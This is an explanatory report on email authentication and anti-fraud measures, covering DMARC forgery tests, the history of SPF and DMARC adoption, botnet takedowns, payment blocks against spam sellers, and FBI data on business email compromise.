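In August 2017 Hu and Wang tested 35 popular email services by sending forged messages to accounts they had opened there. They forged three senders: one with no authentication records, one with SPF, DKIM and a DMARC policy of "none", and Facebook, which had a DMARC policy of "reject". In each sender's name they sent a blank message, one with a harmless link, one with a harmless attachment and a real phishing email, so each service received twelve forgeries.

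At 33 of the 35 services, at least one forgery reached the inbox, and at 30 the phishing email did. Gmail and Apple's iCloud each delivered seven of the twelve to the inbox, and Yahoo delivered four. The results depended on both the sender and the receiver:

| Checks the service made | Number of services | Forgeries reaching the inbox, by forged sender |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | 16 | 3% to 61% |
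| SPF, with or without DKIM | 15 | 43% to 77% |
| None | 4 | 56% to 100% |

The 3% is for forged Facebook messages. The 16 services that checked DMARC let through two of 64, both at iCloud. The same services let in far more when the forged domain had no policy or a policy of "none". Hu and Wang then repeated the test with 60 more domains, 20 of each kind, and found the same pattern. This is the best evidence that DMARC works when the domain has a policy stricter than "none" and the receiving service checks it, and that a "none" policy does little to keep forgeries out.

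Only nine of the 35 services ever displayed a warning on the forgeries they delivered. When Hu and Wang forged the address of someone in the recipient's contacts, 25 services displayed that person's photo, contact card or past emails beside the forgery. Seznam, a Czech provider, put a green check mark and the words "trusted address" on one. These results are nine years old, and the providers may have tightened their rules since.

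Czybik and colleagues summarize several later studies that looked for flaws in the checks themselves. Shen and colleagues got past authentication by exploiting inconsistencies in how mail systems implement the standards. Liu and colleagues found that some providers' forwarding methods let them send forged mail without detection. Deccio and colleagues found servers that ignored errors in SPF records, and Bennett and colleagues found bugs in a widely used program library for checking SPF. In a case study, Czybik's team showed that overly broad SPF lists make forgery easier. These studies show that DMARC has weaknesses even where both sender and receiver use it, though exploiting them takes more skill than forging a domain that has no policy.

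### Do short DKIM keys matter?

A criminal who obtained the bank's private DKIM key could sign forgeries that pass every check. Most DKIM keys use RSA, in which the public key contains a very large number. Anyone who finds that number's two prime factors can work out the private key. The DKIM rules still permit 1,024-bit numbers, which have about 309 digits, but recommend 2,048 bits.

In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures for 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. Kovacs (2026) describes both attacks in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* and adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

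The forgery method poses little threat to DKIM. A Russian news report, Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026), says that forging one signature takes four billion requests. Even if the method works on DKIM's type of signature, the criminal would have to get the bank's server to sign about that many messages, which would take 127 years at one per second. An earlier attack, from September 2026, took 1,380 processor core-years to forge a 1,024-bit signature. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) says that this attack doesn't appear to threaten signatures with padding, a fixed pattern added before signing, and DKIM uses padding.

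Factoring is the more relevant threat, because it needs only the public key, which anyone can download. TechSpot gives an estimate of 500,000 to 1 million core-years for one 1,024-bit key, and quotes the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, who puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars. Antipov reports that DeepMind cut computing costs 3.5-fold. Even if all of that saving applied to factoring, breaking one key would still cost millions of dollars. The largest number of this kind that McPherrin knew anyone had factored had 862 bits (*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, 2026), though McPherrin thinks a government could factor one with 1,024. The findings are a good reason for a bank or ministry to move to longer keys, but they don't yet help ordinary fraudsters.

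Some domains have much weaker keys. For *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time* (2026), the blogger robin collected the DKIM keys of the top million domains and found 386 keys shorter than 768 bits and another 2,122 shorter than 1,024 bits. Another 96 domains use keys that a faulty version of the Debian operating system generated between 2006 and 2008. That version could produce only 32,768 different keys of each type, so anyone can list them all and sign mail as those domains. The keys have stayed in use for up to two decades because DKIM doesn't require owners to replace them. Broken keys are still a tiny part of the problem, because nearly four in five of the top million domains don't enforce DMARC, and a criminal can forge mail from those without any key.

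## Why did checking senders take twenty years, and what sped it up?

The first draft of SPF dates from 2003, but the largest mailbox providers began to require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders only in 2024. For most of that time, a company gained little by adopting the checks on its own. Adoption sped up when large companies agreed to adopt them together, and later when governments and mailbox providers required them.

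### The critical-mass problem

Suppose a mail provider receives 1,000 honest messages and 200 forged ones a day, and senders authenticate 40% of the honest ones. The checks confirm those 400 messages, but the provider can't tell the other 600 honest messages from the 200 forgeries. If it rejects all 800, its customers lose 60% of their real mail, and if it accepts them, all 200 forgeries get through.

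| Honest senders that authenticate | Honest messages lost by rejecting the rest | Honest messages lost per forgery stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | 3 |
| 80% | 200 | 1 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.25 |
| 98% | 20 | 0.1 |

Graham estimated that losing a real message is ten times as bad as receiving spam. If the same ratio holds for forged mail, rejecting unauthenticated mail does more good than harm only once more than 98% of real mail is authenticated. A forged bank email can do more harm than ordinary spam, but even if accepting one were as bad as losing a real message, the provider would have to wait for 80%. Senders also have reason to wait, because a bank that authenticates all its mail gets little protection while providers still accept unauthenticated mail in its name.

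Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, put this in general form. In their model a user adopts a protocol once its benefit exceeds its cost, and the benefit grows with the share of users, x, who have already adopted it:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted. Suppose M is 3 and adopting costs 2, in the same invented units. The benefit then exceeds the cost only when x passes about 33%, which is the tipping point. Below it nobody adopts, even though each user would be 1 unit better off if everyone did.

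With authentication, a receiver also loses mail by refusing everyone who has not adopted it. If that loss starts at 2 units and shrinks in proportion as others adopt, the tipping point rises to about 68%.

The second problem is that the receiver doesn't know which senders authenticate their mail. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob receives an unsigned message that claims to come from Alice. It is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she doesn't. Bob could phone her, but in 2006 the internet had no general, secure way to look up the answer. With one, he could have refused unsigned mail from people who always sign and still accepted it from everyone else. DMARC later let domain owners announce, through a "reject" policy, that they authenticate their mail.

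Ozment and Schechter also listed ways to get past the tipping point. A government or industry body can compel everyone to adopt, or just enough users to get adoption started. It can also subsidize adoption, and groups can agree to adopt together. Ozment and Schechter warned that compelling only some users may not be enough. Credit card companies had required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, yet in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates for 40 million .com domains.

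### The attempt at a single standard

Rival standards divide adopters, which makes critical mass harder to reach. In 2004 an IETF working group called MARID had until August to produce a single standard for listing the servers permitted to send a domain's mail. The two main candidates were SPF, which checks the address in the MAIL command, and Microsoft's Sender ID, which used the header address that seemed most likely to be responsible for sending the message. That address is closer to what the recipient sees.

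Microsoft had applied for patents on its method and offered a free license. On September 2 the Apache Software Foundation, which produces the SpamAssassin filter, refused to implement Sender ID on those terms. In its open letter, *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004), the foundation objected that licensees had to sign an agreement with Microsoft and could not pass their rights on to others. Open-source software depends on being able to pass on those rights, since anyone who receives a program may change and redistribute it. Microsoft also had not disclosed what its pending patents covered. Two days later the Debian Project (2004), which produces a free operating system, announced that it could not deploy Sender ID either.

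In mid-September 2004, AOL dropped its plan to check incoming mail with Sender ID. According to *AOL Dumps Microsofts Sender ID* (Rash, 2004), the company cited weak support among open-source developers but said Sender ID's license had never been a concern for AOL itself. AOL would check SPF, Microsoft would check Sender ID, and both companies would publish records for both systems. A Microsoft spokesman said that having two systems was better than having "five or 10".

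The IETF closed MARID on September 22. Hardie (2004) explained in *IETF MARID Working Group to Close* that members had disagreed from the outset about what the record should contain and how to check it. The available data did not clearly favor either design, and patent licensing added to the disagreement by making it harder to judge the designs on engineering grounds. He recommended trying several designs and reviewing the results.

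AOL resumed its support for Sender ID, in revised form, in October 2004 (Seltzer, 2004, *AOL to Support Sender ID E-Mail Standard*). In April 2006 the IETF published both Sender ID and SPF as experiments, although they could interfere with each other. Some receivers would apply Sender ID's check to records that domain owners had written for SPF, and the SPF specification warned that valid messages might disappear as a result (Wong and Schlitt, 2006, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)*).

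Six years later, *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) reported that about 40% of the million most popular domains published SPF records, and that fewer than 3% of the records surveyed specified Sender ID's check. The two systems gave the same result for more than 95% of a sample of about 150,000 messages, and for about 80% of billions of messages at Hotmail. No data showed that either was substantially more accurate, so either side could have given way in 2004 with little loss of security.

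SPF spread throughout the dispute, so the dispute can explain only part of the delay. In 2007 there were still two camps, one behind DKIM and the other behind SPF and Sender ID, according to International Business Times' *Yahoo, eBay work to block phishing*. Most companies that had installed authentication used it only to monitor mail, because they feared blocking real customers.

### What administrators said

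A decade later, Hu, Peng and Wang asked email administrators why adoption was still low. For *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), they contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine took part. Seven answered open questions in writing and two were interviewed. Three worked at universities, and others ran mail for a payment system, a web host, two advertising services and an online community.

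Hu and colleagues also tested the mail systems of eight participants. Seven checked incoming mail against all three standards, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their own domains. One university administrator explained that checking protects a provider's own customers, while publishing a record mostly helps other providers protect theirs. He therefore wanted the people who wrote to his customers to set up SPF, but had little motive to do it himself.

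The participants gave several other reasons:

- Another university administrator thought that too few others had adopted the standards, and concluded, "it's not worth for me to set it up".
- Two participants pointed out that domains without records paid no penalty.
- Some did not control their own DNS records and had to go through another department or company.
- Large organizations often don't know all the services that send mail for them, because departments buy marketing tools without telling the central IT staff.
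- Several feared that a strict policy would block their own mail, and one said that receivers found it easier to fetch a message from the spam folder than to ask its sender to fix an SPF record.

Nine volunteers out of 4,000 can't show how common each reason was. But the critical-mass model predicts the first two reasons, and the participants' mail systems also fit the model. The last two are about the work of adopting, which would remain even if everyone else had already adopted.

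### A private agreement

PayPal and its parent company eBay, two of the most frequently forged names, acted before authentication was widely adopted. In October 2007, Yahoo began blocking unauthenticated mail in their names, which it could do safely because the two companies had made sure they signed every message. ClickZ's *In War on Phishing, eBay Completes Journey to Total Authentication* reports that the slowest step in such a project is usually finding all the machines that send a company's mail, and that Yahoo helped locate them using the mail it received.

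The agreement solved Bob's problem for a single pair of companies. Yahoo knew that any unsigned message claiming to be from PayPal was forged, and it could still accept unsigned mail from everyone else. Dark Reading's *PayPal outlines strategy to slow phishing* (2008) reports that Yahoo blocked more than 50 million messages in the first few months, and that phishers used Yahoo Mail less afterwards. PayPal suspected that some of them had moved elsewhere.

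Gmail followed in July 2008. It had supported sender authentication since 2004, but the checks work only when large senders sign their mail consistently, as *Fighting phishing with eBay and PayPal* (Taylor, 2008) explained. After a few weeks of testing, Gmail refused forged PayPal and eBay mail outright, and few users noticed. At one point these arrangements blocked an average of 200,000 phishing messages a day, according to *Where did DMARC come from?* (Spam Resource, 2012).

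Private agreements do not scale, since a thousand senders and a hundred receivers would need 100,000 of them. DMARC replaced them with a public record that any receiver can read. According to the DMARC.org page *History*, its founding contributors included the receivers AOL, Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo Mail and the senders Bank of America, Facebook and PayPal. AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo had backed competing systems a few years earlier. Under DMARC they no longer had to choose, because a message can pass with either SPF or DKIM.

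### Government orders

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt the email standards within a year and move to a DMARC policy of "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) reports that the share of agency domains with DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, and later passed 99%. Among the million most popular domains, DMARC adoption rose only from 4.6% to 11.9% between 2017 and 2022, so the general trend can't explain the agencies' increase.

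| Country | Measure for public bodies | Reported DMARC coverage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding order, 2017 | Over 99% |
| United Kingdom | Mandate plus a free monitoring service | Over 99% |
| Netherlands | Comply or explain publicly, 2018 | Over 95% |
| Denmark | Binding order, 2023 | Nearly complete |
| Chile | Voluntary advice, 2024 | About 12% |

These figures were counted in different ways, and governments reported most of the official ones themselves. Mellafe is arguing for a Chilean mandate. Still, the contrast with Chile is large, and the Dutch case suggests that having to explain a failure publicly can work nearly as well as an order.

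Governments had an easier task than the rest of the internet. The US order covered only about 440 domains, all under one authority that could set a deadline and check the result in the public DNS. No government has such authority over the world's domain owners.

### The mailbox providers' rules

Google had some power over senders because they wanted to reach its users. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, and users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) gives that figure and announces stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. Yahoo announced its support for the same changes.

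A bulk sender is one that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Under the 2024 rules, it must pass both SPF and DKIM, and the domain in the From line must match at least one of them. It must also publish a DMARC record, let recipients unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep its spam complaint rate below 0.3%.

Domain owners reacted quickly. The email security company Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* also reports Google's own results for that year: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, a drop of 265 billion messages, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If both figures for unauthenticated mail describe the same messages, about 143 billion still arrived. Valimail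 sells DMARC services, and only Google can check Google's numbers. Still, the growth in public records confirms that the rules had a large effect.

The penalties came in gradually. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. From November 2025, Google stepped up temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks its rules. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google can reject mail that fails SPF or DKIM, or send it to spam. The main penalty for having no DMARC record is losing Google's help with delivery problems, though Google may also slow down such mail.

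### Why a few companies could set the rules

Suppose a shop has 100,000 newsletter subscribers, of whom 40,000 use Gmail and 10 use a small local provider. If Gmail demands authentication, the shop will spend a few days setting it up to avoid losing 40% of its readers. If the local provider does the same, the shop will ignore it, and the provider's customers will miss their newsletters. In Ozment and Schechter's model, Gmail's threat adds enough benefit to make adopting worthwhile even when nobody else has.

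Mailboxes were already concentrated among a few providers when PayPal made its agreements. Radsoft quotes PayPal's security chief, Michael Barrett, as writing in 2007 that about half a dozen providers ran nearly 50% of the world's mail addresses. Gmail alone now has 2.5 billion users, according to Valimail.

Companies have also moved mail for their own domains to large providers. Berezin found that 44.6% of popular domains that receive mail ran their own mail server in 2016, and only 22.4% did in July 2026. Google hosted mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next named provider had 1.9%. Google's sender rules don't cover mail to these business accounts, but administrators who host their mail with either company no longer have to install the checking software, because the provider runs it for all its customers.

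This concentration made the rules possible. It also means a mistake by Google could affect more than a fifth of these domains at once, and a mistake by Microsoft about a sixth.

### Records without protection

Berezin argues that the 2024 rules turned DMARC into a formality, because most domain owners who publish a record stop at a policy of "none". Valimail found that most email marketers publish "none" without an address for reports, so they can't see who is forging their mail. Hu and Wang's tests showed that such a policy does little to keep forgeries out of inboxes.

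The objection is right about these records, but the rules also require the mail itself to pass. A company that has found all its sending services and made SPF and DKIM work has done most of what enforcement needs. Google also lists rejection or delivery to spam as the penalty when a bulk sender's From line doesn't match its authentication, whatever the sender's DMARC policy. However, Google says elsewhere in the FAQ that it generally follows the domain's own policy when a message fails DMARC, so forgeries of a domain with a "none" policy may still get through.

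Enforcement has also grown a great deal. In October 2017, about 22% of the popular domains that published DMARC enforced it, or roughly 10,000 domains. In July 2026 the share was 46.9%, or about 215,000 domains. That percentage has fallen recently, which can happen even while the number of enforcing domains rises, if the number of domains publishing a policy of "none" grows faster. Nobody has shown how much of the growth in enforcement came from the providers' rules, and some of it probably came from companies protecting their own names, as PayPal did.

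The main difference between the US order and Google's rules was that Homeland Security required "reject", while Google required only a record. Most domain owners seem to do only what is required. Google probably set the lower requirement deliberately, since suddenly requiring "reject" would have blocked real mail from companies that had not yet found all their sending services. Google expects to eventually require the From line to match both SPF and DKIM, but it has announced no date for requiring enforcement.

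## Did laws, takedowns and payment blocks reduce spam?

The main US law against spam had little measurable effect. Shutting down the servers that controlled spam-sending machines cut spam volume by a third or more within days, but other machines soon made up much of the difference. Cutting spammers off from the banks that processed their card payments did more lasting damage to the sellers, although most of the long-run fall in spam came before that campaign was under way.

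### The CAN-SPAM Act

The CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in 2003, took effect in January 2004. It regulates email whose main purpose is advertising but does not ban it (Altorelli and McGovern, 2004, *FTC Declines to Create Do-Not-Email Registry*). Advertisers may write to strangers without permission, but they must use a truthful sender address and subject line, include a postal address, and stop writing to anyone who asks them to. Ordinary companies could follow these rules cheaply, but someone selling counterfeit pills through hijacked computers could ignore them and was hard to find.

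The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), internet providers and US states all brought cases under the law, and the FTC listed these cases in a later report to Congress. But spam's share of email kept growing until about 2008. It might have grown faster without the law, so Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act* (2009) used about two million spam emails from 1998 to 2008 to look for a break in the trend. Kigerl found that the law had no observable effect on the amount of spam, or on compliance with two of the three requirements examined.

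Congress had also told the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, but the agency's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against it. According to Virus Bulletin's *FTC says no to 'Do Not Spam'* (2004), the FTC had considered a list of individual addresses, a list of whole domains, and a system in which an independent third party would deliver all unsolicited advertising and leave out anyone on the list. It concluded that it could not effectively enforce any of them. According to SC Magazine's *FTC forgoes anti spam register*, honest advertisers would respect a list of addresses, but spammers would use it to find working ones, so people who signed up would probably get more spam.

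The FTC wanted sender authentication first, because enforcement depends on knowing who sent a message. It announced a summit on the subject for that fall. The IETF's attempt to set a single authentication standard failed in September.

### McColo and Rustock

By then most spam came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers controlled through a few servers. McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed the control servers of six major botnets, and complaints to the company achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes how the Washington Post took its findings to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both disconnected McColo on November 11, 2008. The hijacked computers still worked but no longer received instructions.

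Estimates of how much spam fell after McColo was disconnected ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, measured a drop of about 60% and suggested that the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed some of it. McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, Telia, and the botnets resumed sending spam until Telia cut it off a few hours later. This is good evidence that the disconnection caused the drop.

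Clayton checked seven weeks of incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam fell sharply. Most of the spam that disappeared was the easiest kind to stop. Messages to addresses that did not exist fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000, and blocklists caught proportionately less. People with good filters would therefore have noticed less of a change than the headlines suggested.

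Spam began to rise again two weeks after the shutdown and took four months to recover fully, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam grew by an average of 1.2% a day in the first quarter of 2009. If that growth compounded, spam volume would have nearly tripled in three months. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or running them below capacity to avoid exposing another host.

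Later shutdowns of hosting companies had shorter effects. Spam recovered in less than a month after 3FN went offline, and in two days after Real Host did. Security companies then targeted the botnets themselves, and in late 2009 they crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) found that this and several similar operations had no dramatic effect on spam, because spammers bought, rented or deployed another botnet.

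Rustock was a bigger target. Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011) estimates that it sent up to 13.82 billion spam messages a day, and 28.5% of all botnet spam in March 2011. On March 16, Microsoft and law enforcement shut down dozens of its control servers. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that day that the servers had stopped working almost simultaneously. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) says that daily spam fell from about 52 billion messages to 33 billion. But spam for March as a whole was down only about 2%, partly because the shutdown came halfway through the month and partly because other botnets sent more, including Bagle, which became the most active.

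### How much a spammer earned

In spring 2008, researchers at the University of California infiltrated a botnet called Storm to measure what spam earned. Storm's master servers sent orders through proxies to the worker machines that sent the mail. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines and use them as proxies, then rewrote some of the orders passing through so that some of the spam linked to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where they could count the visitors.

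In one campaign, bots following the altered instructions sent nearly 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy over 26 days. Only 28 people tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million messages, and their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88. The researchers' proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. From that share, the researchers estimated that the whole botnet took in about $9,500 on each day the campaign ran, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. Half of that would probably go to the pharmacy. These estimates rest on only 28 attempted purchases from one campaign.

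At the market price of about $80 per million messages, sending this campaign's spam would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times its sales. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. With profits this thin, a modest rise in costs might have put such a spammer out of business.

Replacing hijacked computers was easy, though. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that tricked people into installing its software. The researchers estimated that these campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day, which helps explain why the effects of botnet shutdowns were so brief.

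### Finding the scarce part

Sending mail is only one part of the spam business. In the 2011 study *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the delivered goods. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, and bought pills, fake watches and pirated software from the stores behind them.

In one case, the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The link's domain came from a Russian registrar and had a name server in China. The store's website was hosted in Brazil and its payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later. The store belonged to an affiliate program, a business that runs the shops, handles payment, and typically pays spammers 30% to 50% of the sales they bring in.

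The researchers asked which of these parts would be hardest to replace:

| What the business needs | Alternatives available | Cost and time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Bank to accept card payments | Few banks willing to take the risk | Days or weeks, plus setup fees and money the old bank may keep |

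The 76 purchases that researchers could trace went through only 13 banks, and three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. The 95% figure assumes that all stores in a program used the same bank, since the researchers did not buy from every store. Their repeat purchases mostly supported that assumption. Only one new bank appeared in four more months of test orders.

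Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to banks listed as handling spam sellers' accounts. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### Cutting off the banks

In practice, payment blocks relied on complaints from brand owners, such as drug and software makers. An investigator bought a counterfeit product from a spam-advertised store and sent the evidence to Visa or MasterCard. The card network identified the seller's bank and told it to act. A bank that did not could be fined or, in the worst case, lose its right to open merchant accounts. Visa strengthened these rules in June 2011.

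McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tested whether this worked. They tried to place 676 orders with 40 affiliate programs over about two years, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints, and could therefore see which accounts stopped working after one. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then looked at how each program took its next payment:

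| Next payment after an account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint against a drug seller (32) | Complaint against a software seller (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Drug sellers usually found another bank, but switching was expensive. Banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue as insurance, and a seller who left could lose more than $1 million. Sellers of pirated software fared much worse. From November 2011, one large software maker complained about every program it could find and each new account they opened, so even banks that specialized in risky clients had reason to refuse them. The programs began closing within weeks, and one forum member wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. The numbers in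 the table are small, and sellers may have refused some orders only because they suspected an investigator.

The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- Some drug sellers telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of their identity documents. After one program began asking for photo ID, a spammer who worked for it said that only about 10% of his orders went through.
- Two software programs stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, since only a brand's owner could complain about it.
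- Drug sellers switched to generic versions, which carried no brand name to complain about.
- Many disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Almost 50% of the pharmacy transactions in the study's last eight months carried the wrong business code, compared with about 10% in 2010.
- One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

Some of these methods drove customers away, and others broke card network rules that banks enforced even without a brand owner's complaint. Software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that neither kept them in business.

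### Removing phishing sites

Phishers don't need a merchant account, because they steal passwords instead of selling goods. Banks have mostly responded by asking hosting companies and registrars to remove the fake websites. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked reported phishing sites repeatedly until they disappeared. Ordinary sites lasted about 62 hours on average, but half were gone within about 20 hours. Sites run by one gang, which spread them over many domains and machines, lasted about 95 hours.

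Most victims arrive sooner than that. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this using the server logs of a company that phishers often impersonated. Many phishing pages load images from the real company's website or send visitors there afterwards, so the logs show when people visited the fake page. The study counted 4.8 million visitors in a year. The average campaign lasted only 21 hours from its start to its last visitor, and at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered fraud.

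Browser blocklists can act faster than takedowns because a browser maker can warn its users without waiting for a hosting company. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng et al., 2009) tested eight browser tools on 191 phishing sites less than half an hour old. Most tools caught under 20% of the sites at first, and the blocklists included 47% to 83% of them after 12 hours. But 63% of the campaigns had lasted less than two hours. In the later study, detection still came about nine hours after the first victim on average, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. Removal and blocklists therefore do little for a campaign's earliest victims, though they protect later ones.

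### Did the gains last?

Spam eventually fell from peaks of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion, according to Symantec data that Krebs on Security used in January 2013. Most of that fall came before the Rustock shutdown in March 2011. Just before it, spam was already down to 52 billion messages a day, or about 1.6 trillion a month. The software maker's campaign against merchant accounts started eight months after the shutdown, so neither can explain most of the decline. No single earlier shutdown had a lasting effect. Several pressures may have combined, including better filters, which left spammers with fewer customers for each message sent.

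The payment campaign is still the best example of an attack on the spam business. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars and could get a seller's account closed that took weeks to replace, whereas a spammer could replace a domain faster than anyone could remove it. The card networks also had contracts with every bank involved and could fine them, much as Google could later refuse mail from senders that ignored its rules. However, McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises sellers' costs, but that persuading them to quit takes relentless follow-up against every program.

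## Why did phishing losses keep rising after spam was under control?

By the mid-2000s, filters were good enough that most people saw spam only in their junk folders. But reported annual losses from business email compromise (BEC) rose about twelvefold between 2015 and 2025, to $3 billion. Filters detect bulk mail and sender authentication detects forged domains, but criminals increasingly wrote to a few chosen people, used real accounts they had hijacked, or telephoned. Account defenses came later, and few people use the best ones. Staff training has helped only slightly.

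### Eleven years of complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has taken reports from victims, most of them American, since 2000. It received its first BEC complaints in 2010, according to the FBI's *2015 Internet Crime Report*. The figures below come from the FBI's annual reports, except those for 2017 and 2018. The 2017 figures come from PYMNTS (2020) and eWEEK's *FBI Internet Crime Center Reports $2.7B in 2018 Fraud*, and the 2018 figures come from SecurityWeek. The last column shows losses per complaint.

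| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7,837 | $246 million | $31,000 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $360 million | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | $675 million | $43,000 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1.30 billion | $64,000 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | $1.78 billion | $75,000 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
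| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Until 2019, both the number of business email compromise (BEC) complaints and the average loss were rising. Since then the number of complaints has hardly changed, and the growth has come from a larger average loss. Total BEC losses rose only 11% between 2022 and 2025, roughly in line with US consumer prices, so they seem to have leveled off at a high amount. Most of the increase came before criminals had capable chatbots, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime in 2025.

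Reported losses from ordinary phishing are much lower. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, more than of any other crime, but losses of only $216 million. That figure understates the harm because each complaint is now counted under a single crime type. If a criminal steals a password and uses the mailbox to send a false invoice, the loss will probably be counted as business email compromise.

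### What the complaints leave out

The FBI's *2016 Internet Crime Report* repeats an estimate that only 15% of American fraud victims report the crime to law enforcement. If that share has grown, better reporting accounts for some of the increase in the table. But even if the share of losses reported to the FBI rose from 15% in 2015 to 100% in 2025, that would explain less than a sevenfold rise.

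The categories have also shifted. In 2015 the FBI counted business email compromise (BEC) separately from "email account compromise", the same fraud aimed at individuals, which had 281 complaints. It later merged the two. The 2015 figure for BEC losses is over $263 million in the FBI's text but $246 million in its table. In 2019 the FBI still allowed one complaint to have several crime types.

The choice of measure matters even more, because the FBI's public warnings use "exposed" losses, which include money that criminals tried to steal but didn't get. *Spam Campaign Business E-mail Compromise Pilfers $215 Million* (Kerner, 2015) reported the FBI's first widely publicized count, 2,126 victims from October 2013 to December 2014. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2015) listed 8,179 victims and $799 million in exposed losses by August 2015. The crime may have grown quickly in those months,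 but publicity probably also led victims to report older cases.

The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) puts worldwide exposed losses at $55.5 billion from October 2013 to December 2023, based on police reports and bank filings as well as victims' complaints. The complaints alone account for $21.7 billion. The yearly losses in the table add up to only $14.3 billion for 2015 to 2023, but they are the best guide to the trend.

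### Where the fraud went

Targeted fraud pays far better than bulk mail. The average business email compromise (BEC) complaint in 2025 reported a loss 45 times as large as the total sales from the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign. That much money can make it worthwhile for a criminal to spend days studying one company.

The FBI's annual reports show how the method changed:

- **2010:** Forged emails, intercepted faxes and phone calls told American companies to pay their Asian suppliers into new accounts.
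- **2013:** Criminals hijacked or forged the accounts of chief executives and finance chiefs and ordered wire transfers.
- **2014:** They hijacked employees' personal email and sent payment requests to vendors in the contact lists.
- **2015:** They posed as lawyers handling secret or urgent business.
- **2016:** They asked for employees' tax forms instead of money.
- **2019:** They posed as employees and asked payroll departments to change their bank details.
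- **2022:** They spoofed the phone numbers of real businesses to confirm false bank details.

DMARC can't catch scam emails sent from hijacked accounts. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to get past DMARC. Some mail programs show only the sender's display name and hide the address. Some file-sharing services also let users add a personal note to an invitation, so a criminal can put a link in a real notification from a trusted company.

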